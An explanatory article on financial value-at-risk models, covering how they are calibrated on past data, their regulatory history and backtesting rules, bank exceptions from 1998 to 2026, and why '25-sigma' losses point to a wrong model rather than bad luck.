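# Financial risk models calibrated on calm periods and their failure in crises

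## What a financial risk model does and what it takes from past data

A financial risk model estimates how much money a collection of investments could lose over a stated period and how likely such a loss is. Banks and hedge funds run these models every day. Managers use the results to limit the positions traders may take, and regulators use them to decide how much capital (the owners' money, not borrowed money) a bank must have to absorb losses.

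Almost all the numbers in a financial risk model come from past market prices. If prices moved little during the period the modeller used, the estimated loss is small, and a firm that trusts the estimate may build up positions that it cannot hold when the market becomes more volatile. In 1998, and again in 2007 and 2008, firms with elaborate models lost far more than their models had predicted.

The most widely used risk measure is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. *Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009) gives the example of a portfolio with a weekly VaR of $50 million at the 99% level. If the model is right, the portfolio has a 1% chance of losing more than $50 million over the next week.

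### From a list of positions to one number

A bank knows what its holdings are worth today but not what they will be worth tomorrow. The modeller therefore treats tomorrow's value as a random variable and gives it a probability distribution (Holton, 2002, *History of Value-at-Risk*). Value-at-risk (VaR) is one number calculated from that distribution.

A hypothetical bank holds $60 million of shares and $40 million of government bonds. To model its risk, the modeller collects the daily returns of the shares and the bonds. A return is the percentage change in a price over a period, so a share that goes from $100 to $98 in a day has a daily return of -2%. The returns come from a calibration window, which is the stretch of past data used to set the model's parameters. A typical window is the last 250 trading days, about one year.

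From the window the modeller first works out each asset's volatility, or sigma, the standard deviation of its returns over a stated period. It is roughly the size of an ordinary move. Say that it comes to 1% a day for the shares and 0.5% a day for the bonds. A one-sigma day then means a gain or loss of $600,000 on the shares and $200,000 on the bonds. (A "5-sigma" loss is five standard deviations below the mean, which for these shares would be a fall of about 5% in a day.)

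The two amounts cannot simply be added, because shares and bonds do not always fall together. Correlation, a number from -1 to 1, measures how closely two returns move together. At 1 they rise and fall in lockstep, at 0 there is no linear relation between them, and at -1 one falls in proportion as the other rises. If the correlation in the window was 0.2, the sigma of the whole portfolio, in millions of dollars, is

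√(0.6² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2) = √0.448 ≈ 0.67.

With a correlation of 1, the result would have been 0.8. The difference is the bank's diversification benefit, and its size depends on the correlation the modeller estimated from the window.

To get from sigma to a probability, the modeller must assume a shape for the distribution. The traditional choice is the normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve defined entirely by its mean and sigma. On this curve, about two days in three fall within one sigma of the mean. The modeller then finds a quantile, the value below which a given share of outcomes lies. Only one day in a hundred should turn out worse than the 1% quantile of daily results, which on a normal curve lies 2.33 sigmas below the mean. Daily means are close enough to zero to ignore, so the bank's one-day VaR at 99% is 2.33 × $0.67 million, or about $1.56 million. At 95% the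 multiplier is 1.65 and the VaR is about $1.1 million.

Real portfolios depend on many more market prices and rates, but according to Holton, the most common method in the industry by 1993 was essentially this one. A portfolio that depends on a hundred prices and rates requires a hundred volatilities and 4,950 correlations, all estimated from the same window. Some banks use historical simulation instead of assuming a bell curve. The modeller applies each past day's returns to today's positions, ranks the resulting profits and losses, and reads the quantile directly from the ranking. Other banks have a computer draw thousands of random scenarios from a distribution fitted to past data.

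In the example, only the list of positions describes the present. The volatilities and the correlation come from the window of past data, and the normal curve is an assumption. Once the modeller has chosen that curve, the size of ordinary losses determines the size of rare ones, so the bank can calculate a loss of $1.56 million without ever having had one that large.

The result is also easy to misread as a worst case. Nocera points out that the $50 million in his example is the least the portfolio would lose in the worst 1% of weeks, and it doesn't measure how much larger the loss might be. Expected shortfall, the average loss in those worst cases, is a later attempt to fill that gap.

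The effect of a loss on a firm also depends on its leverage and the liquidity of its assets. Leverage is the ratio of assets held to the owner's own capital. If the invented bank has $20 million of its own and has borrowed the other $80 million, its leverage is 5, and a 1% fall in the value of its assets reduces its capital by 5%. Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. A dealer can usually sell $1 million of US government bonds in minutes at the quoted price, but the owner of a $1 million house may have to wait months or accept much less.

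VaR only partly accounts for leverage. It rises when a firm borrows to buy more shares, but Nocera reports that it was the same whether the firm had borrowed for ten years at a fixed rate or with loans the lender could call in at any time. Two banks with identical portfolios could therefore report the same VaR even though one might have to sell everything the next morning.

### What banks use the number for

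VaR was first used internally, to set limits on traders' risk. Till Guldimann, who ran the team that developed VaR at the American bank J.P. Morgan, told Nocera that when a trader reached his limit and wanted a larger one, he used to ask around whether the man was any good. Once the bank had restated all its limits in VaR, Guldimann could compare each trader's profit with the risk taken to earn it, and a trader who made more money with a lower VaR had a good case for a higher limit. VaR limits also made different businesses comparable. An oil desk and a yen desk have their own measures of price sensitivity, which cannot be added together, but both can state a possible loss in dollars.

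A VaR limit indirectly limits leverage, but only loosely. If the invented bank sets its limit at $1.56 million and both volatilities then halve while the correlation stays the same, the limit allows it to hold $200 million of the same mix of shares and bonds, up from $100 million. The bank can borrow the extra $100 million without breaking any rule or changing the limit, which raises its leverage from 5 to 10. A 10% fall in the value of its assets would then wipe out its capital, compared with 20% before.

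In the late 1990s the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required firms to publish a quantitative measure of their market risk, and VaR became the usual way to comply. Bank regulators also based capital requirements on VaR.

### J.P. Morgan, RiskMetrics and the 1996 Basel amendment

The ideas behind VaR are much older than the name. Holton traces them along an academic line and a regulatory one. In 1952 the economists Harry Markowitz and A. D. Roy independently published ways of choosing a portfolio that took account of how its parts move together. Roy wrote that one must estimate the inputs "from information about the past", while Markowitz wanted to combine statistical techniques with "the judgment of practical men". The industry later followed Roy more than Markowitz.

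In 1980 the SEC revised the "haircuts" that securities firms had to deduct from the value of their holdings when calculating their capital. It used a statistical analysis of past returns to set deductions that would cover, with 95% confidence, the losses during a 30-day liquidation. Holton regards this as a rudimentary VaR and reports that securities firms soon adapted it for internal use. In 1986 and 1987 Kenneth Garbade of Bankers Trust described much more refined VaR measures for bond portfolios, in research reports that went only to the bank's institutional clients and attracted little attention.

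The demand for a single number came from changes in the business. During the 1970s and 1980s futures, options, swaps and securitised loans multiplied, creating more ways to take on leverage. A single derivatives trader, in Holton's words, "might leverage or deleverage his employer a hundred times a day". Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, had been a foreign-exchange trader and knew he could learn little about the bank's total risk from its desks' separate reports. Guldimann's team took about seven years to produce a measure that covered all the desks, the loss that the bank had a 95% probability of not exceeding over the next 24 hours. By the early 1990s Weatherstone was receiving it every day at 4:15 p.m., just after the market closed, in a report that listed each desk's estimated profit or loss beside its risk.

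In October 1994, J.P. Morgan gave the method away in a package called RiskMetrics. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, the package contained a fifty-page technical document and a free data set of volatilities and correlations for roughly twenty markets. Firms that adopted it no longer had to build a risk model from scratch, and the method quickly became the industry benchmark. As a result, many firms now took their estimates from similar data by similar steps.

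Regulators took it up through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres. The Committee's 1988 capital accord dealt with credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay, but did not specifically cover losses from changes in market prices. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for those losses. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed.

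The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the terms. A bank that chose the models approach had to calculate VaR every day at the 99% level, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, from at least one year of data. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days. Supervisors could raise the multiplier above three if a bank's losses exceeded its VaR too often. Banks could scale a one-day VaR to ten days, usually by multiplying it by the square root of ten. For the invented bank, this turns $1.56 million into about $4.9 million, and if its VaR has been steady for sixty days, the charge is about $14.8 million. The charge would be the same for the portfolio of twice the size at half the volatility.

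Many banks objected to the multiplier, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Basle Committee kept it, partly on the grounds that market prices often show "fat tails", meaning far more extreme moves than a normal distribution allows, and that no model can adequately capture exceptional events. It did give way on correlations. The 1995 draft would have made banks add up their VaR for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities with no allowance for diversification among them, but the final text let banks use the correlations they found in their data if their supervisor was satisfied with the method. The G-10 countries had until the end of 1997 to put the rules into force. The OCC, the US regulator of national banks, records in *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996) that the American agencies published their rules in September 1996.

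The model that failed in the crash of October 1987 was portfolio insurance, a hedging technique that investors had developed from option theory in the late 1970s. Its users sold shares as prices fell, to imitate the protection of an option to sell at a fixed price. Accounts of this history often present the crash as a failure of VaR, but VaR was not yet an industry standard, and Weatherstone would not receive J.P. Morgan's version for years. VaR became standard after the crash and probably in part because of it. Nocera notes that many risk models have since used that day, on which the US market lost more than 20%, as their worst case. But the growth of derivatives and leverage, which Holton puts at the centre of his account, was well under way before 1987 and would have created a need for such a measure anyway.

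### Two assumptions

Every step in calculating VaR from the positions depends on the calibration window resembling the period that follows. The Basle Committee acknowledged in 1996 that volatilities and correlations "can change abruptly", and that a short window that fell in an unusually long stable period could produce a very low measure of risk. A long window responds slowly when conditions change. The Committee considered making banks use two observation periods, decided that the costs generally outweighed the benefits, and settled on the minimum of one year. The multiplier of three gives some protection, but it only scales up the VaR the model produces. If a calm year has made the VaR five times too low, tripling it gives only 60% of the correct VaR, before any cushion is added.

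The second assumption is that the bank's own trades do not move the market. This is reasonable for the bank in the example, which is small and holds $100 million of liquid securities. It is much less reasonable when a firm holds a large part of a market, or when many firms hold the same things and respond to the same signal. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Danielsson (2000) objects to risk models because market data are endogenous to market behaviour, meaning that prices partly result from what traders do, including what they do in response to their risk models.

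After 1998, critics described how VaR limits could cause a spiral of selling. A shock raises volatility, which raises the VaR of every bank that holds the affected assets. Some banks hit their limits and sell. If they sell the same assets at the same time, prices fall further, volatility and correlations rise again, and more banks hit their limits. Jorion, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, disputes that the Basel rules had any such effect in 1998. He argues that the capital charge moves too slowly to force panic selling, because it is based on at least a year of data and a sixty-day average, and that banks held far more capital than the rules required. He also cites a study by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien, who found that the daily trading revenues of six US commercial banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000,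 much lower than if the banks had held nearly identical positions.

This is a good defence of the capital charge but a weaker one of VaR limits in general. A trader's limit applies to today's VaR rather than a sixty-day average, and hedge funds and investment banks used VaR without being subject to the Basel charge. An average over 27 months could also hide a few weeks in which all six banks lost money together.

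## How a calm data window lowers value-at-risk

Suppose a portfolio's daily returns have had a volatility of 0.6% over the past year. Assuming a normal distribution, its one-day VaR at 99% is 2.33 × 0.6%, or 1.4% of the portfolio's value. If daily volatility then rises to 3%, a 1.4% loss is less than half a standard deviation. A bank still using the old VaR would see losses exceed it on about 32% of days instead of 1%, or about every third day instead of two or three times a year.

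Banks recalculate VaR daily, so the figure rises from 1.4%. How quickly it rises depends on how much weight the modeller gives each past day.

### Three calculations and how fast they react

The invented bank with $100 million of shares and bonds used the variance-covariance method. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models* (Nieppola, 2009) describes an extra step that real portfolios need at the start. The modeller maps each holding onto a small set of standard instruments, so that a ten-year bond with annual coupons becomes ten bonds that each make a single payment. In the simplest version, each day in a 250-day window has the same weight, 0.4%, and the variance (the square of sigma) is the average of the squared returns. In the calm year that average is 0.6², or 0.36. If the next day brings a 3% move, a squared return of 9 replaces one of about 0.36. The average rises to 0.39, sigma rises to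 0.63%, and VaR rises from 1.4% to 1.5%, although the correct VaR at the new volatility is 7%.

Historical simulation reads the VaR from a ranking of past days instead. Since 1% of 250 is 2.5, the VaR is roughly the third-worst loss. Nieppola lists the method's ability to capture fat tails as an advantage, provided that the window contains them. But the VaR depends on only a few days. Suppose the three worst losses of the calm year were 1.7%, 1.5% and 1.4%. When the market turns, a first loss of 4% pushes the old 1.5% loss into third place, so the VaR rises from 1.4% to 1.5%. A second 4% loss raises it to 1.7%. The VaR comes from the crisis itself only after a third large loss. When losses exceed 1.4% on 32% of days, three such losses take about nine trading days on average. In a 1,000-day window, the VaR is the tenth-worst loss, and ten such losses take about six weeks. A 4% gain would not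 change the VaR, although it is just as good a sign that volatility has risen.

J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics package used exponentially weighted volatility, a form of the variance-covariance method that gives recent days more weight. Each evening the modeller updates the variance with the day's return, r:

σ²(tomorrow) = 0.94 × σ²(today) + 0.06 × r²(today).

The 0.94 is the decay factor. The latest day has a weight of 6% and the day before it 5.6%, and the weight halves about every eleven trading days. After one 3% move, the variance is 0.94 × 0.36 + 0.06 × 9 = 0.88, which gives a sigma of 0.94% and a VaR of 2.2%. The modeller replaces r² with the product of two assets' returns to update their covariance, which is then used to calculate their correlation.

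The table shows the results of all three calculations after volatility jumps from 0.6% to 3%. The figures assume that the squared move on each turbulent day equals the average at 3% volatility, and that losses in the historical window exactly follow normal distributions. The correct VaR is 7.0% from the first turbulent day on.

| Turbulent days so far | Variance-covariance, equal weights | Historical simulation | Exponential weights (0.94) |
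|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 60 | 3.6% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

An exception is a day on which the loss exceeds the VaR stated for that day. On these figures, the equally weighted model would have about five exceptions in the first twenty turbulent days, and the exponentially weighted model about two. The VaR from historical simulation rises as slowly at first as the equally weighted model's, but is higher after about ten days. This is because a window of 230 calm days and 20 turbulent ones contains far more extreme losses than a normal distribution with the same variance would. Historical simulation captures these losses by ranking the actual data instead of using the 2.33 multiplier, which assumes a normal distribution.

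A longer window makes the slow methods even slower to react, but a modeller needs many days of data to estimate a one-in-a-hundred loss. Nieppola describes the choice of window length as a trade-off between reliable tail estimates and recent data. If a 250-day window weights every day equally, VaR falls on the day a crash drops out of it, even if nothing has happened in the market.

For capital calculations, regulators favored estimates that respond slowly to new data. The 1996 amendment required the observations in a weighted scheme to have an average age of at least six months. The RiskMetrics decay factor of 0.94 gives an average age of about sixteen trading days, so a bank could use those weights to set limits for its traders but not to calculate its capital charge.

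### What a backtest can detect

A bank backtests its VaR by comparing each day's VaR with the profit or loss that followed and counting the exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeded VaR. At 99% confidence, it should expect 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made this count part of the capital rules. Each quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past twelve months, and the total determines which of three zones it falls into.

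| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| | 6 | 3.50 |
| | 7 | 3.65 |
| | 8 | 3.75 |
| | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

The Basel Committee chose increases in the multiplier that should roughly bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier rises by 14%, from 3 to about 3.4. The Committee noted that fat tails could require a larger increase. In the yellow zone, the increase applies unless the bank shows that its model is sound. In the red zone, it is meant to be automatic.

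The backtest uses one-day VaR even though the capital charge uses ten-day VaR, because a trading desk's positions can change completely in ten days. The Committee also urged banks to run the backtest twice, once with actual profits and once with the profit the bank would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions. Actual profits can include steady fee income, which can hide losses that the model missed.

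With so few expected exceptions, luck matters a great deal. Take a model whose VaR really covers only 97% of days, so that losses exceed it three times as often as they should. If the days are independent, its chance of having four exceptions or fewer, and so staying in the green zone, is

Σ C(250, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4, which is about 0.128.

A value-at-risk (VaR) model with 97% coverage instead of the intended 99% has about a 13% chance of passing the Basle Committee's backtest. At 98% coverage, with twice as many exceptions as there should be, the chance is 44%. An accurate model has an 11% chance of landing in the yellow zone or worse through bad luck. The Committee published these probabilities and chose three zones because no single cut-off would keep the risks of passing a bad model and flagging a good one both low. A model that passes can still understate risk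 considerably. If returns are normally distributed, VaR with 97% coverage is 1.88 standard deviations instead of 2.33, about a fifth too low.

A backtest compares VaR with the losses that occurred, and in a calm period those losses come from the same conditions as the calibration window. The model in the example has a VaR of 1.4% and about 2.5 exceptions during the calm year. It rightly passes, because 1.4% was the correct figure for every day that year. More data would reduce the role of luck, but only if conditions stayed the same. Ten more years at the same volatility would make the pass more convincing, but they would provide no information about a year with 3% volatility.

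When markets become turbulent, the penalty is late and small. A bank using equal weights would enter the yellow zone after about a month of turbulence, and even the maximum multiplier of four cannot make up for a VaR that is five times too low. The Committee also allowed supervisors to be lenient if a major market shift caused all the exceptions at once. They could simply require the bank to update its estimates quickly, although the Committee wanted this only in the most extraordinary circumstances. This leniency is somewhat reasonable, since ten exceptions with one cause are weaker evidence of a badly built model than ten with separate causes, but that distinction is less reassuring to the bank's creditors.

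### Exceptions at banks from 1998 to 2026

Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the daily 99% VaR of six US banks with the banks' daily trading results. On the whole the VaRs were conservative, with fewer exceptions than the 1% standard allows. But the exceptions bunched together in the turmoil of late summer and autumn 1998, and some of the losses went far beyond the VaR. Berkowitz and O'Brien then built a rival VaR from each bank's past profits and losses, using a GARCH model, a relative of the RiskMetrics recursion in which volatility also drifts back towards a long-run average. The GARCH VaR was usually lower than the bank's own, yet it adapted better when volatility changed, even though it used no information about the bank's positions.

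Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found much the same a decade later, using daily data from seven large international banks. The banks overstated VaR before and after the crisis of 2007–09. During the crisis, some banks had too many exceptions, in clusters, while others overstated it. Simple GARCH models easily outperformed the banks' own models, and a version with fatter tails than the normal curve captured the extreme losses reasonably well. Tran and Tran blame the banks' choice of models.

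This finding is consistent with the claim that calm data make VaR too low, because the two concern different days. Before the crisis, the banks' VaR was too high for the next day's trading, which was calm, but it could still be much too low for trading a year later. If the bank in the example had padded its VaR by half, to 2.1%, it would have had almost no exceptions in the calm year, but at a volatility of 3% it would still have had one about every fourth day. Padding is a poor substitute for a model that reacts to changes in volatility, because it makes the figure too high in the calm period and too low in the crisis.

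In the trade press, Campbell's *A VAR, VAR better thing?* reported a surge in exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, with several banks having more than one. Campbell's *The risk of value-at-risk* reported that exceptions soared again in 2008 and that VaR itself rose sharply at most of the leading banks, especially in the last quarter. The crisis was more than a year old by then, although markets were also at their most volatile in those months. Banks' published counts are hard to compare because, as the Risk.net article *Exceptions to the rule* notes, European banks reported VaR at 99% and most US banks at 95%, a level at which 12 or 13 exceptions a year are normal. The article also argues that exceptions had proved useless for predicting which banks would fail.

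Nieppola tested the VaR software of a large Finnish investor on portfolios of shares, bonds and share options over 250 trading days from December 2007 to November 2008. The software severely underestimated risk, especially for the shares and options. Nieppola is cautious about blaming the software, because VaR models are known to be accurate only in normal markets. That caution is reasonable, but the limitation is a serious weakness in VaR, since a firm needs its loss estimates most when markets are abnormal.

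A bank should expect about 0.6 exceptions a quarter, meaning days when its loss exceeds its value-at-risk. Goldman Sachs reported two to US regulators for the last quarter of 2018, when markets were turbulent. They were its first in over two years, according to *Goldman suffers first VAR breach since 2016*. Bank of America reported seven for the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic reached the markets, according to *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*.

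*Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports the total number of value-at-risk exceptions each quarter at about three dozen banks that calculate capital with their own models. From the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021, the banks together had at most seven exceptions a quarter. Between the end of 2021 and early 2023, as interest rates rose and war broke out in Ukraine, the quarterly total ranged from 10 to 30. It later fell, then rose to 15 in the last quarter of 2024.

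If 35 banks each had exceptions on 1% of days, the total would be about 22 a quarter. The quiet quarters were far below that, and even the volatile ones were mostly below it or not far above. The models look conservative on a long-run average, but the exceptions are bunched together, which is a problem because a bank needs enough capital to get through a single bad quarter.

The tariffs that President Trump introduced in April 2025 produced another cluster of exceptions. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR breaches* reports that Goldman Sachs lost $153 million and $142 million on its two exceptions that quarter, and that JP Morgan lost $188 million over two. JP Morgan already had earlier exceptions, and its capital multiplier rose to 3.5. People familiar with the bank told Global Trading that the increase followed automatically from the number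 of exceptions, and the Basle table supports this, since 3.5 is the multiplier for six. Global Trading nevertheless presents the increase as a crackdown by the Federal Reserve. None of the six largest US banks had an exception the next quarter, according to Global Trading's *Equity, FX swaps at US banks surged to record high in Q3*.

The calm ended in the first quarter of 2026, which closed with a war in Iran. Goldman Sachs had three exceptions that quarter, and JP Morgan and Bank of America had two each. *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* (Walker, 2026) reports that Goldman's multiplier rose above three for the first time in more than a decade. *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* records one exception at the bank in the last quarter of 2025 and two in the second quarter of that year. Goldman therefore had six exceptions in twelve months, enough for a multiplier of 3.5 on the Basle scale.

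Goldman was also taking more risk. Mint's *Masters of the game* reports that Goldman's VaR rose 40% from the previous quarter, while JP Morgan's was roughly flat. If VaR rises in line with the true risk, exceptions should not become more frequent, so Goldman's three exceptions suggest that its VaR had not risen enough, though three is a small sample. JP Morgan had two exceptions with hardly any change in its VaR.

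By August, VaR for shares at the top US banks had reached its highest level since 2020, led by Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JP Morgan (Buttle, 2026, *Equity VAR at top US banks hits highest level since 2020*). Exceptions at US banks then more than doubled in the third quarter, and Bank of America and Goldman Sachs received higher capital multipliers (Buttle, 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*). Mint's *US bank earnings* describes that quarter as one of high oil prices and a worldwide selloff in bonds, and a high VaR for shares does little to account for bond losses.

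Under the Basel Committee's plan, expected shortfall should have replaced VaR in the capital rules by now, but repeated delays have kept VaR in use in the United States.

### Why calm can itself add risk

Calm markets can change banks' behavior as well as their risk estimates, because a lower VaR lets banks take larger positions under the same limits and with the same capital. If many firms do so, low measured risk leads to high actual risk, and losses are larger when volatility returns.

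Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer looked for this pattern in *Learning from History* (2018). They collected data on share-price volatility for 60 countries, in some cases going back to 1800, and separated each country's slow trend from the deviations around it. Volatility well below trend predicted banking crises, particularly when it had stayed low for several years, but the level of volatility did not predict crises. Credit tended to build up between the period of low volatility and the crisis. Danielsson and his colleagues connect this with the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that stability encourages borrowing, which then ends the stability.

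Their data cover many more crises than the history of VaR does, which makes the result more persuasive than any account of 2008. VaR cannot be the main cause, because no bank used it for most of those two centuries. Lenders and investors evidently became bolder in quiet times without relying on a formula. VaR may make the response faster and more uniform, since it turns a fall in volatility directly into a larger permitted position, but this kind of study cannot measure that added effect. Low volatility is also not much use as a warning, because the signal strengthens over years of calm and a bank cannot use it to choose which year to sell.

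The capital charge rises and falls with VaR, and its increases tend to come after the shock. *US bank VAR-based charges surge in volatile first quarter* reports an average rise of 23% at eleven large dealers in the first quarter of 2018. After the market swings at the end of that year, charges at the eight largest US banks rose 23% in a quarter, according to *Last orders at the VAR*. A healthy bank can manage increases of that size. In a severe crisis, the increase is larger and comes when the bank has just lost money and new capital is expensive, so selling assets may be the cheapest way to comply. Jorion replies that the sixty-day average is too slow to force anyone into panic selling. His reply has some merit, but the slow increase also leaves the bank with too little capital for the first weeks.

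There is a good case for VaR that reacts quickly, because volatility comes in clusters and a turbulent day is therefore evidence about the next one. In both studies of bank VaR, the models that used this evidence outperformed the banks' own. After five turbulent days, a risk manager using the exponentially weighted VaR would see 3.8% instead of the equally weighted 1.7%, and could start cutting positions. If only a few firms act on the early warning, they can sell before prices have fallen far.

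A VaR that responds quickly to rising volatility also falls quickly when markets calm. Suppose volatility has been 3% for a long time and then returns to 0.6%. After sixty calm days, the exponentially weighted VaR has fallen from 7% to 1.8%, so a trader with an unchanged limit can hold almost four times as much. An equally weighted VaR would still be 6.1%. The faster measure helps a bank cut risk early in a crisis, but it also lets the bank take on that risk again soon afterwards. If every firm uses the same decay factor, they may all receive the signal to sell on the same morning.

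A bank can avoid part of this conflict by using a fast VaR for traders' limits and a slow measure for capital. Regulators moved in this direction in 2009 by adding stressed VaR, which takes its volatilities from a past crisis regardless of current conditions. But neither fast nor slow weights help on the day the market turns. All three methods give 1.4% in the first row of the table, and by then the bank has already borrowed the money and bought the assets based on that figure.

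## Why "25-sigma" losses showed that the model was wrong

If a fund sizes its positions by the volatility of a calm period, its first large losses after the calm ends will measure many standard deviations, or sigmas. The best-known example is from August 2007, when David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such move would not be expected in the history of the universe.

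### The losses of August 2007

Viniar was explaining the losses of Global Equity Opportunities (GEO), a quantitative long/short fund that Goldman managed. Such a fund uses a computer model to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the two sides are equal in value, market-wide moves roughly cancel out. In slides from Goldman's asset-management arm, Daniel describes how an optimiser then calculates which portfolio has the highest expected return within a risk budget. Like a VaR limit, this budget allows larger positions when estimated volatility is low.

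GEO lost more than $1 billion in the week of 6 August, about a third of its value, according to MarketWatch's *Goldman's GEO fund gets $3 billion injection* (2007). The following Monday, Goldman put in $2 billion and outside investors added $1 billion. In its statement that day, Goldman Sachs (2007) valued the fund at about $3.6 billion before the new money and said that quantitative funds in general were suffering from overlapping trades, a surge in volatility and higher correlations.

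Hedge funds do not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy similar to the ones the funds used. Each day it buys the US shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to how far each was from the average. It makes money when prices reverse and loses money when they keep moving in the same direction. Prices keep moving in the same direction while somebody is selling off a large portfolio, so the strategy's losses are a useful gauge of forced selling.

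The strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund that wanted to keep earning the 1998 return would have needed almost four times the leverage. Khandani and Lo therefore also calculated the results at 8:1 leverage, which by their count means $100 million of shares bought and $100 million sold short on $25 million of capital. The last column below divides each basic return by the strategy's daily volatility in 2006, which was 0.52%.

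| August 2007 | Basic return | Return at 8:1 leverage | Size in sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | -1.16% | -4.64% | 2.2 |
| Wednesday 8 | -2.83% | -11.33% | 5.4 |
| Thursday 9 | -2.86% | -11.43% | 5.5 |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | 11.4 |

By Thursday evening the leveraged strategy had lost about a quarter of its capital. A fund that kept all its positions through Friday would have finished the week down only 1.72%, but many managers had already cut theirs.

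In July, many funds lost money on credit, particularly on securities linked to American subprime mortgages. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk then needed cash, or wanted less risk, and sold its share portfolio because shares were easy to sell. In their explanation, closing these positions pushed down the shares that funds with similar models had bought and pushed up the ones they had sold short. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further against everyone who still held them.

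They call this hypothesis tentative and could not identify the seller, but the pattern of prices supports it fairly well. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general market decline cannot explain the losses on those days. The simulated losses were worst among companies of intermediate size, where strategies like this one could still be profitable and the shares were liquid enough for a large fund. The rebound on Friday would be very strange if the earlier moves had reflected bad news about hundreds of separate companies.

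### Waiting times under a normal distribution

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the expected wait for a daily loss of a given size, assuming normally distributed losses and 250 trading days a year.

| Loss | Chance on any day | Expected once in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 0.135% | 3 years |
| 5 sigma | 0.000029% | 13,932 years |
| 7 sigma | 0.00000000013% | 3.1 billion years |
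| 25 sigma | 3 × 10⁻¹³⁶ % | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

The waiting times grow quickly because the height of the normal curve is proportional to e^(-k²/2), where k is the number of sigmas. Each extra sigma therefore reduces the chance of a loss by a larger factor than the one before. A 4-sigma loss is about 43 times rarer than a 3-sigma loss, while a 25-sigma loss is about 45 billion times rarer than a 24-sigma loss. Commentators in 2007 said that a 25-sigma event happens once in 100,000 years, but under a normal distribution the wait is about 10¹³⁰ times longer.

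The same sensitivity makes the waiting times almost useless as measurements. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell 20.5%. Chandrashekaran (1998) uses a daily volatility of 0.96%, estimated over two decades, which makes the fall roughly 20 sigma. Price Action Lab's *Lessons From The October 1987 Stock Market Crash* uses a volatility of 0.809%, estimated only from data between 1960 and the crash, which makes it 25 sigma. Both windows are reasonable choices. On Dowd and colleagues' figures, a 20-sigma loss should happen once in about 10⁸⁶ years. Lowering the volatility estimate by 0.15 percentage points lengthens that wait by a factor of about 10⁴⁹.

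### Luck or a bad model

There is a simpler explanation than cosmic bad luck, as Haldane, in *Why banks failed the stress test*, told his audience when he was the Bank of England's director for financial stability: the model was wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong the case is. Before the loss, a risk manager has some doubt about the model, however small. After the loss,

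odds that the model is wrong = prior odds × (chance of the loss if the model is wrong ÷ chance of the loss if it is right).

The calculation needs an alternative model. One choice is Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with a power-law tail. Scaled to have the same sigma as the normal curve, it gives a 25-sigma loss a chance of about 2 in a million on any day, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ under the normal curve. Even if the manager starts out almost certain of the normal model and gives the alternative only one chance in a million of being right, a single 25-sigma loss makes the odds about 6 × 10¹²⁵ to 1 in favour of the alternative. To go on believing in the normal curve, the manager would have had to start by giving the alternative a probability below about 10⁻¹³², which requires more certainty than anyone can have about anything in finance, even the accuracy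 of the recorded prices.

The argument also works for much smaller losses. If the manager starts with a 1% doubt about the model, a 3-sigma loss raises it to only about 5%, because such a loss is just five times as likely under the alternative as under the normal curve. A 5-sigma loss raises it from 1% to 97%. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy had passed that point by Wednesday evening.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, makes the same argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) under the name "Wittgenstein's ruler". If you measure a table with a ruler you have no reason to trust, you may learn more about the ruler than about the table. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. He reports that at least two of its partners called its losses a "10 sigma" event and thought this excused them.

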